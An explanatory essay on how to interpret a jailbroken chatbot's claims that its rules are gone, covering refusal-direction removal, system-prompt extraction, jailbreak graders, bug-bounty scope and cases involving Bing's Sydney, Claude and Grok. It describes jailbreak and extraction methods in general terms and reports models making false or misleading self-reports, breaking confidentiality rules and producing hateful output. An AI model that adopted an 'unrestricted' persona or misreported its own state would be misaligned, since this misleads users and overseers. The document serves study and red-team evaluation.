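# What a jailbroken model's statements about its own altered rules show

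## Where a model's rules are kept and three ways to read a claim that they have changed

A jailbreak is any input or alteration that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Along with the content it would otherwise withhold, a jailbroken model sometimes produces a statement that its restrictions are gone, that its filters are off, or that it can now answer anything. Such a statement is a self-report, meaning any output from a model about its own rules, behaviour, history or internal state.

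The announcement is a report only if the model had restrictions that could be lifted, someone lifted them, and lifting them caused the announcement, so that the same model with its restrictions in place would not have produced it. The last condition is easy to overlook, because a sentence can be true without being caused by the fact it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model learned that sentence in training and could produce it without inspecting its own architecture.

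### Rules as text and rules as dispositions

Some of a chatbot's rules are text. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, usually places a block of instructions called the system prompt before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the web, desktop and mobile versions of Claude start every conversation with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not apply when developers call the model from their own software. A model processes the system prompt like any other text in its input, so it can in principle quote the prompt, and anyone who has the original can check the quotation. Outsiders often do not have the original. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt but not the versions used when web search is on.

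A language model refuses harmful requests mostly because of its training. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of, which then stay fixed while people use it. After a long first phase of training on general text, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights to make some replies more likely and others less likely. Anthropic described one version of this process in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document on how the company wants the model to behave. Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, replies that follow it, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic can use this material to train later models. The company warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution.

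Such training gives the model a tendency to refuse in some contexts and comply in others. This tendency exists only as a pattern spread over the weights. The model has no list of prohibitions that it could check for missing entries.

One case is hard to classify as either text or disposition. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss, while extracting the system prompt of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5, obtained a 14,000-token passage about Claude's character and values (a token is a word or part of one). Weiss knew that earlier Claude models had invented sections of their system prompts and suspected the same here, but when he regenerated the reply ten times, the only difference was one dropped parenthesis. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the passage came from a real document on which the company had trained the model, and that most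 extractions were faithful to it, though not always completely accurate. The document had never been in the system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) notes that the full constitution, which Anthropic released seven weeks later, is more than ten times as long as the published Opus 4.5 system prompt.

A model can sometimes recite a text about its own dispositions, but this is evidence that it remembers the rules, not that it follows them. If someone later trained its refusals away, it might well still recite the same text.

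### What a jailbreak changes

The most common jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, disguised requests and gradual persuasion over many turns, change only the conversation. The weights and the system prompt stay the same, so the next user gets the same model as before. The model's disposition to refuse depends on context, and the attacker has found a context in which the model doesn't refuse. Taken literally, the model's announcement that its rules have been deleted is false, even if it goes on to answer everything the user asks.

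Other jailbreaks change a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern that can be present more or less strongly. Lindsey obtained a direction for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Someone with access to the running model can strengthen or suppress such a pattern. Refusal also has a direction, which people suppress to stop a model from refusing.

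Changes to a model's weights last beyond the conversation. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares changes made by fine-tuning on examples, by reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others), and by abliteration, which removes refusal by suppressing the internal direction associated with it.

Activations can also be read without altering anything. The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that someone trains to recover a property of the text from the activations alone. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, trained probes of the standard form

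*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* stands for the activations, *w* for a learned direction, *b* for a learned offset and *p* for the estimated probability that, say, a sentence is positive in tone. Their probes were right on 73.1% of test items on average, so a probe is a fallible instrument too.

A jailbreak by conversation removes nothing from the model, but it leaves a transcript full of hints that something unusual is going on. Altering the weights does remove something, yet the text shows no sign of this at first, because the altered model receives the same first message as the unaltered one. The altered model can find evidence of the change later by reading its own replies. Lindsey notes that a model may notice it has been jailbroken because its earlier turns look out of character, an inference any other reader of the transcript could make.

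### What the statement is about

"My restrictions are gone" can refer to at least four things, and different evidence settles each.

| Object of the statement | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of instructions | "My system prompt no longer forbids this" | The operator's actual text |
| Future behaviour | "I will answer any request" | Putting requests to the model and counting refusals |
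| Present internal state | "Nothing in me is pushing towards refusal" | Measurements of activations |
| History | "Someone removed my safety training" | Records of the alteration, or comparison with the original weights |

The four often don't match. After a jailbreak by conversation, the claim about behaviour may be right while the claims about wording and history are wrong. When a fine-tuned model runs with its old system prompt, its history has changed but its instructions have not. Models also make falsely reassuring claims. In sample replies in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, altered versions of the open model Qwen rated themselves no more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests.

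A model's accuracy about one object, such as its system prompt, is no reason to trust what it outputs about another, such as its activations. When a model quotes its system prompt correctly, it has copied text from its context.

### Confabulation

One reading of the announcement is that the model made it up. Confabulation is a fluent, sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from the process it describes, and the classic evidence for it concerns people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. Virtually all of them denied that position had mattered when asked directly.

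Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from a stock of theories about what usually causes what, rather than from a memory of the process. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking stockings, unlike their place on the table. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, described in the same paper, tested the idea more directly. Women read a job applicant's file and then rated how much each of several facts in it had influenced their judgments of the applicant. Observers who had never seen the file made the same ratings from a bare summary of each fact. The two groups' ratings correlated between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the judgment. Both groups were accurate about judgments of intelligence, for which there is a good common-sense theory; their ratings correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the observers. For how much the readers liked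 the applicant, their ratings correlated with the true effects at −0.31.

Under the resulting criterion, which later work on language models has adopted in various forms, a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report such processes correctly. Their subjects were also explaining why they had made a judgment, which is harder to get right than whether one is in a given state. The criterion best fits announcements that give a cause, such as "I can answer this because my filters have been disabled".

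Language models do produce text of this sort. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description had six steps and ended with several readings of the poem aloud, which the model could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan think the description is most likely a complete fabrication, but they favour the explanation that the model was imitating the self-reports of human writers in its training data, which they class as role play.

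### Role-play compliance

The role-play account comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A language model continues text, so if the text opens by describing a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The conversation then adds to that description or overwrites it, and a user can, deliberately or not, lead the model into a role its designers never intended. The training text contains many novels and films about machines that turn on their makers, so a suitable prompt brings out that character. In a jailbreak, role-play compliance means that the model outputs what a freed machine would say because the conversation calls for that character.

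Shanahan and colleagues accept that a jailbreak shows that a model trained on the whole range of human behaviour can support unpleasant characters, but they deny that it reveals a hidden speaker with an agenda. In their view, it is "role-play all the way down". They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that has supposedly thought of an object has not chosen one. It produces answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a character may say it has been liberated when no liberation has taken place.

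Shanahan and colleagues write about base models, which have had only the first phase of training, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their metaphor. Their account may therefore not apply to jailbroken models, which by definition have had further training that taught them to refuse.

### Accurate report

The remaining possibility is that the claim is correct and the model made it by introspection. Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, which excludes a model that infers its condition from its own earlier replies. Finally, the model must in some sense have registered the state before putting it into words. Lindsey illustrates this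 last condition with a model whose activations someone has pushed towards the word "love". Asked for its thoughts, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the push made that word more likely, without having registered the state first. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence that any model meets this last condition.

Much of the dispute is about privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same text lacks. Aoki and colleagues compare it to hunger, which a person knows without watching their own behaviour but others must infer from signs. Comșa and Shanahan had proposed a weaker standard for introspection, under which an accurate report counts if a causal process links it to the state it describes, even when that process runs through text the model has already written. Their example was a model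 estimating its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at many sampling temperatures and to judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature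 no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence.

Even privileged access may not amount to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. This rule would reliably detect tampering without representing the system's own states as such. It would still be useful for learning whether someone has altered a model, even if it isn't introspection. Researchers have not settled whether models have privileged access at all; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, calls the results mixed.

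### Telling the readings apart

A single announcement fits all three readings. They part company once an experimenter varies one thing and holds the rest still.

If the announcement is an accurate report, an altered copy of a model should announce a change and an unaltered copy given the same text should not, and someone who sees only that text should be unable to predict which copy will announce it. If the model is complying with a role-play request, the announcement should appear when the conversation calls for an unrestricted model and disappear when it calls for a strict one, whether or not anyone has altered the model. Internal measurements can add to this test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompted personas change a model's assertions but barely change what probes read as true. If the model is confabulating, it should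 still give an explanation when asked plainly why it complied, even if nobody has requested a character. A different model given the same transcript should offer much the same explanation, with equal accuracy.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest an easier check: regenerating the answer many times. Invented answers should vary widely in meaning, whereas a falsehood that the model absorbed from its training data should come out nearly the same each time. This works well on details, such as the date when somebody supposedly switched the filters off, but less well on the central claim. The errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected were consistent, and people who had never been in the experiment made the same ones because everyone drew on the same theories. "Someone has disabled my filters" is a similarly common explanation, and a model could repeat it every time without any basis. Consistency across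 answers helped to show that the document Weiss extracted from Claude was genuine, but only Anthropic's confirmation settled the matter.

### What the statement is worth as evidence

A reader who wants to know whether someone has altered a model can set the three readings aside for a moment and ask how often altered and unaltered models make the statement. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second:

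likelihood ratio = P(statement | altered) / P(statement | unaltered).

The odds that a model is altered, given the statement, equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of altered models and 85% of unaltered ones declare themselves free when a prompt invites them to. The ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If one model in ten is altered to begin with, the declaration raises the probability that a model is altered from 10% to about 10.5%. It is almost worthless as evidence, even though nine in ten altered models described themselves correctly.

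Now suppose, again with invented figures, that nobody raises the subject, and that 30% of altered models and 1% of unaltered ones announce a change unprompted. An announcement is then 30 times as likely from an altered model, and it raises the probability that the model was altered from the same starting point of 10% to about 77%. Silence would lower it only slightly, to about 7%. The model could use the same words in both examples, but their value as evidence depends on the circumstances, and above all on how often unaltered models say the same thing in those circumstances. A transcript of a single jailbroken model can't show that rate.

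A high ratio does not by itself establish privileged access. Altered models might claim a change more often only because their context contains several of their own harmful replies, and a person would learn as much by reading those replies. To isolate what the model's claim adds, an experimenter has to compare the two rates on the same visible text, as Lindsey did by putting the same question to models with and without an artificial change to their activations.

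## How red teams decide whether a jailbreak worked

Researchers have to decide which models are jailbroken before they can measure how often those models announce that their restrictions are gone. Red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, routinely make this decision. They take a list of requests that a model should refuse, rewrite each one using some type of attack, and score the replies. The share scored as successes is the attack success rate, the main figure in most papers on jailbreaks.

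Human scores are the most trusted, but they are slow and expensive to collect. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) used up a $2,500 budget on human labels for 1,361 replies. Researchers who need to score many more replies usually use software.

### Keyword scoring

The simplest program searches each reply for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the reply as a success if it finds none. If a model responds to a forbidden request with only "Restrictions lifted. I can help with anything now", the program counts that as a success. It also counts gibberish and answers to other questions as successes, but counts a reply that opens with an apology and then gives full instructions as a failure.

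More elaborate graders have made the same mistake. Souly and colleagues show a reply in which a model laughs, says it no longer cares, and then only repeats fragments of the request. Two earlier automated graders, a scoring prompt for GPT-4 and a content-moderation tool, rated this reply 100% jailbroken.

A scorer of this kind can create the link between announcements and jailbreaks that a researcher wants to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team makes 100 attempts. In 40 of them, the reply opens by announcing that the restrictions are gone, but only 10 of those replies answer the request. Of the other 60 replies, 20 answer without an announcement and 40 refuse. A keyword search counts 60 successes, 40 of them with an announcement, and finds no announcements among the failures, so the announcement looks like perfect evidence of a jailbreak. Someone who reads the replies for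 content counts only 30 successes. The announcement appears in 33% of these (10 of 30) and in 43% of the failures (30 of 70). That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, which makes the announcement weak evidence that the attack failed.

### Empty jailbreaks

An empty jailbreak is an attack that stops a model from refusing but gets nothing useful out of it. One example from Souly and colleagues is an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an alarming reply. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, read the replies in full, and found most of them vacuous or incoherent.

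Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model read the request and the reply, write out its reasoning, and give three marks. The final score is

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2.

*Refused* is 1 if the reply refuses and 0 otherwise. The grader marks *specific* and *convincing* from 1 to 5, and the program rescales these marks to run from 0 to 1, so a 2 becomes 0.25.

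If a model replies "Restrictions lifted. The answer is PLACEHOLDER", with that literal word in place of the information, it has not refused, so *refused* is 0. If the grader gives 1 for *specific* and 2 for *convincing* (rescaled to 0 and 0.25), the score is (1 − 0) × (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. If a detailed answer replaces the placeholder and gets marks of 5 and 4, the score rises to (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. If the model says its restrictions are lifted but then declines to help, the score is 0. The formula has no term for the model's claims about its own rules, so those claims can affect the score only by changing the grader's marks. A keyword search would give full credit to both the placeholder and the detailed answer.

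To test the method, five people rated four models' replies to 17 types of attack. One of the models, Dolphin, had been trained not to refuse. Souly and colleagues took the median human rating as correct and compared automated graders with it. The table gives each grader's average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between its ranking of the attacks and the human ranking.

| Grader | Average error | Rank correlation |
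|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked only whether the reply refuses | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench, a model fine-tuned to grade jailbreaks | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The keyword search overrated the average reply by almost half the scale. Its negative correlation is a more serious problem, because the attacks it ranked highest tended to be those that people found least useful.

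Souly and colleagues hypothesize that attacks which overcome refusal also make a model less capable. A poor reply to an ordinary jailbreak could come from either reluctance or inability, so they ran two experiments that ruled out reluctance. In the first, they tried 37 types of attack on Dolphin, a model that answers forbidden requests even without a jailbreak. In the second, they applied the same attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to produce the worst answers.

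A model that says "I can now answer anything" is claiming to be both willing and able to answer. After many of these attacks, only the claim about willingness is true. But two methods in which another language model rewrites the request got high-quality answers, and an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 attacks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models tested. The models of 2024 were therefore easy to jailbreak, even though most published attacks on them were less effective than claimed.

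### Fluent answers that are wrong

A specific, convincing reply can still be false. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, meaning output that departs from the request, the context or the facts. A model may write a speech against abuse when asked for abusive text, ignore material the user supplied, get facts wrong, or become repetitive and incoherent. Some attacks make this more likely by filling the prompt with irrelevant or garbled text, or by disturbing the model's internal activations.

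The BabyBLUE benchmark adds checks in three stages. First, a classifier and then a reasoning model decide whether the reply breaks the rules. If it does, the second stage checks whether it is coherent and uses the context it was given. In the last stage, depending on the request, the evaluators run code in an isolated environment, compare technical claims with reference answers from human experts, or measure how toxic a passage is.

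Human experts reviewed 200 replies and judged 110 of them harmless. Of those 110, the keyword method that accompanies AdvBench, an older set of forbidden requests, had counted 55 as successful jailbreaks, HarmBench 40, and BabyBLUE 11. The two stricter checks also missed fewer of the 90 harmful replies. HarmBench missed 20 and BabyBLUE 22, while the keyword method missed 50. Half of the 200 replies came from BabyBLUE's dataset, which Mei and colleagues had designed around their evaluators, so the comparison probably favors BabyBLUE somewhat. Where no expert answer exists, BabyBLUE's factual check relies on the knowledge of an uncensored language model, which can be wrong.

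BabyBLUE's evaluators check the content the user asked for. A reply could begin with "My filters are off" without any of them testing whether that is true.

### Graders that miss real answers

StrongREJECT and BabyBLUE both lower inflated success rates, but graders can also undercount successful jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) studied small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Many researchers use these models as graders because they run on a single graphics processor, cost nothing per query and never change. The study used four sets of 900 replies, each produced by combining 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack. Every grader classified the same replies as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish.

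Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, labelled none of the 900 replies from Google's Gemma 3 12B as compliant. Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 (19.9%) as compliant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as the reference, labelled 128. Human annotators rated a sample of 89 replies under a slightly finer scheme. After Bin Safi weighted the sample to represent the whole set, the compliant share was 28.2%.

Llama nevertheless agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the 900 replies. Labeling every reply a refusal would have produced nearly as much agreement, since 71.6% of them were refusals according to the reference. A developer who relied on Llama's labels would have concluded that the attacks never worked.

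Of the 128 replies labelled compliant in the reference, Llama labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. Bin Safi attributes this to surface style. The grading instructions described evasion as drifting into fiction, role play, general education or disclaimers without harmful detail, and several attacks present a harmful answer in those styles. The small graders apparently responded to the style. Across the two main sets, Llama labelled no replies to requests framed as fiction as compliant, while 41 were compliant according to the reference. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the grading instructions. The study also covers only graders that had to answer with a single word, and leaves out small models fine-tuned for safety grading.

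Jailbroken models often announce their freedom from the rules in the voice of a character, which makes these replies easy to misgrade. If an "unfiltered" persona introduces itself and then answers in full, the reply resembles those that small grader models tend to label evasive. A keyword search can make the opposite error, counting the introduction as a successful jailbreak even when no answer follows. Two red teams using these two tools on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it complies when it announces its freedom.

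Bin Safi recommends printing how many replies a grader put in each class. From Llama's counts for the Gemma replies, 180 evasive and none compliant, a reader would have seen at once that something was wrong. Bin Safi also asks researchers to publish the full grading instructions and to report the compliance rate next to the non-refusal rate. Empty announcements would count as non-refusals but not as compliance. Claude Opus 5 labeled 114 of the Gemma replies, nearly 13%, as neither refusing nor complying. People also find these cases hard to classify. Two annotators agreed on 78.9% of the replies they both rated.

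The choice of grader also affects comparisons between original and altered models. Bin Safi cites a 2026 finding by Tamsal and Rusert that this choice can inflate the measured change in a fine-tuned model's safety about threefold.

### What the bounty programmes accept

When an AI company runs a bug bounty, it pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, so its rules have to state what counts. When Anthropic tested a set of protective filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gave 183 participants ten forbidden questions and recognised a universal jailbreak only if the model "provided a detailed answer to all of the queries". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions in a new chat with no earlier messages. Neither company would have paid for a transcript in which the model only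 declared itself unrestricted.

These were special contests, and the companies' standing programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks and false statements by the model. Anthropic's policy of May 2026 limits its general bounty to flaws in infrastructure and code, and lists "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations" as out of scope. People who find a jailbreak can write to a separate address "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". xAI likewise directs jailbreak reports to its safety team and ordinary security reports to its bounty programme. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and "model hallucinations" from its policy on assigning CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities.

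The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March also excludes jailbreaks, although the company runs occasional private contests for them. The bounty covers AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. If hostile text takes over someone's agent and makes it do harm or leak data, the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. For other harmful actions by an agent, a report must show "plausible and material harm". A statement by the agent that it has escaped its rules meets neither test, even if the attacker can reproduce it reliably.

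Exclusions like these are the norm. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly addressed AI risks. The in-scope rate was 27% for jailbreaking and 17% for hallucination, compared with 90% for model extraction, the theft of a model through its outputs.

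The published terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have no clause specifically about a model announcing that its restrictions are gone. The closest is in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, which lists "Model hallucination where the model pretends to run arbitrary code provided to it" among the submissions that typically earn nothing. A chatbot can print the output of a program that never ran, just as it can report any other action that never happened. OpenAI had a similar rule when it launched its first bounty in 2023; according to htxt.co.za, the exclusions included "Getting the model to pretend to do bad things".

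As of December 2024, the same item in Microsoft's terms also covered hallucinations in which the model would "supposedly leak the system/meta prompt". The word "supposedly" allows that the leaked text may be invented. The current terms omit the word and exclude all attempts to extract the prompt, whether or not the extracted text is genuine.

Other programmes pay for extracted prompts, with conditions. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, such a report qualified "only when sensitive information is present in the extracted preamble". Google excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session, and its dedicated AI bounty of October 2025 also excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. 0DIN, a bounty programme independent of the large laboratories, lists $100 for an extracted system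 prompt and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that produces restricted content.

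## Deployed chatbots whose statements could be checked against their instructions

In a few cases since 2023, a chatbot described its rules and the operator later confirmed the text, published it, or gave its own account of what had changed. These cases mostly concern the wording of a chatbot's instructions and the history of changes to them, which are two of the four things a self-report can be about.

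### Bing's "Sydney" rules

In February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, the chatbot recited a list of rules to a user named Kevin Liu. According to the extract in Willison (2023), the chatbot's name is Sydney, and it must not reveal that name or write jokes, poems or stories for influential politicians. The list ends with a statement that the rules are "confidential and permanent".

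Microsoft confirmed within days that the rules were genuine. In The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*, Caitlin Roulston, the company's director of communications, said Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat experience. Microsoft did not release the original text, so outsiders had to rely on its confirmation and could not compare the rules with the original line by line.

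The model most likely recited its rules from the system prompt, which it was processing throughout the conversation. The name Sydney could also have come from the web. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020, and Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user complained about its replies. Such a complaint is an unlikely source for a list of rules.

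The rules the chatbot recited were genuine, but they were a poor guide to its behaviour. One of them forbade it to disclose the name Sydney, yet The Verge reported that it kept telling people "I am Sydney". The rules were also not permanent. According to BGR, Roulston called them "part of an evolving list of controls".

Bing could also search the web, which made its statements about its own rules harder to interpret. By 13 February, according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a user had asked it to look up news reports about the leak, and it responded with hostility. From then on, it could have found its rules in the press as easily as in its prompt. On 14 February, Microsoft confirmed that the recited rules were real. The next day, according to the same article, the chatbot said it had spied on one of its developers at Microsoft, fallen in love with them and then murdered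 them.

### The guidelines document from Claude Opus 4.5

The document that Richard Weiss recovered from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 came from the model's training rather than its context. The first signs looked like an ordinary error. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, the model had begun to hallucinate fragments of a supposed section about its "soul".

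Weiss came to believe the text was real partly because of its small mistakes. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms 'Soul Document' Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) quotes Weiss's reasoning: "Too stable to be pure inference. Too lossy to be runtime injection." Weiss used "runtime injection" to mean text that the operator inserts into the conversation. A model can usually copy such text exactly, whereas it may drop or change words in a passage it remembers from training. The errors therefore also suggested that the text came from training.

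Willison had seen the document but waited to write about it until Anthropic confirmed it was real. Amanda Askell confirmed it and said that Anthropic was still revising the document and that staff had come to call it the "soul doc", which is close to the label the model had produced. The final version, which Willison puts at over 35,000 tokens, is more than twice as long as the passage Weiss recovered. The difference can't be used as an error rate, because Anthropic kept editing the document after training the model on it.

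Researchers testing whether a model has memorised a text usually start with a passage that they know or suspect is in the training data. In the procedure that *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out, they measure how likely the model is to generate this passage, and claim memorisation only if the result passes a calibrated threshold. Weiss had no such passage, only the model's own output, and had to judge that text by how consistently the model repeated it.

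### Why agreement across samples counts

Regenerating an answer is a useful check because a chatbot normally picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model that has matched an earlier answer so far has a 99% chance of matching the next token too. The chance that it repeats a 1,000-token passage exactly is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a model does repeat such a passage almost word for word, something must be fixing nearly every token. Either a system prompt in its context or a memorised document would do this.

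People who collect system prompts rely on this reasoning. *AISPA* (2026), a study of AI products' system prompts, draws on six public collections. Their maintainers reported checking that a chatbot returns consistent text in separate chats and that the text is plausible for the product. The second check is weak, since a model that invents a system prompt tends to invent a plausible one.

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that a prompt recited by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for semantic similarity to the version the company had published. The recited prompt had the right policy tags, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and correct details about subscriptions. The score measures closeness of meaning rather than the share of words that match, so a prompt missing one crucial "not" might still score well. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since 2025, so a later model could have learned parts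 of them in training.

Agreement is weaker evidence when a model can repeat the same invention. Let *a* be the chance that all the repeats agree if the text is real, and *s* the share of invented texts that the model would repeat reliably anyway. For the remaining inventions, let *e* be the chance that any one repeat agrees by accident. After *m* repeats that all agree,

likelihood ratio = *a* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e*^*m*).

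Here the ratio compares real texts with invented ones, instead of altered models with unaltered ones. If, for illustration, *a* is 0.95, *s* is 0.10 and *e* is 0.2, one matching repeat gives a ratio of 0.95/0.28, or about 3.4, which raises an even chance that the text is real to 77%. Ten matching repeats give about 9.5 and raise it to 90%. A hundred give practically the same result, because accidental agreement is already negligible at ten and the ratio can't rise above *a*/*s*. Further samples can rule out chance agreement, but not an invention that all the samples share.

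A chatbot can give many users the same invented answer for several reasons. If the operator has set the randomness to zero, the model will repeat almost any answer when asked the same question. The training data may contain a fake prompt or another product's prompt, and a leading question may produce the same guess in many users' chats. Models that search the web may also find the same false answer there. In July 2025, Willison quoted xAI's explanation of why its new model, Grok 4, gave strange answers when asked for its surname. xAI said that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Every user who asked could have received that answer from the same source.

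Grok's explanations of its suspension the following month show that agreement among a chatbot's replies can mislead. The social network X, where Grok answers users in public, briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025. Grok then posted that it had been suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. NDTV reported that Grok repeated the claim in other posts, and The London Economic found several users sharing similar replies. But another reply said Grok had been suspended for identifying a person in adult content, and Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory explanations. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. X gave no official reason. Someone who had collected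 only the replies about Gaza would have found them strongly consistent, even though nobody has confirmed the cause they gave.

Matches between collections of leaked prompts have a similar limit. They are reassuring if the maintainers worked separately, but less so if one copied from the other or both recorded the same made-up text. Changing the question and turning off web search make the samples more independent. Matching details that nobody would guess, such as an odd code name, are also stronger evidence, provided they were not already public. *AISPA* found 38 prompts in only one of its six collections and relied on the maintainers' checks for those.

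### Grok's instructions on South Africa

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. When one user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address it, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported a more specific claim, that the instruction was to accept the narrative as true.

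xAI responded late on 15 May. An employee, it explained, had made an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of company policy (Newsday (2025) carried the statement). So Grok was right that somebody at xAI had given it an instruction on the subject. "My creators" suggested a company decision, though, and xAI denied that there had been one. Since xAI did not publish the wording of the change, nobody outside the company can tell whether Grok had described the instruction accurately.

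Nolan and Smith's article appeared that morning, hours before xAI's statement, so Grok did not get its explanation from the statement. xAI said the change was in the system prompt, so Grok may have read the instruction there. But an outsider could have guessed the same explanation. Three months earlier, Grok had blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer had blamed an employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The user's question also implied that something had made Grok behave this way.

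Grok later gave CNBC the opposite answer, saying it had not been programmed to discuss the subject, according to eWeek. By then it seemed to be working normally again. A system prompt contains only a model's current instructions, so if xAI had already removed the instruction, Grok would have found no trace of it in the prompt. Grok could therefore have read both prompts correctly and still been wrong about its past.

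### Grok and the "woke filters"

The closest case to a jailbroken model announcing its altered rules came in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. When asked about its recent changes, it told one user that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". It told another that the updates had "unchained my truth-seeking side". *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* (2025) records both replies.

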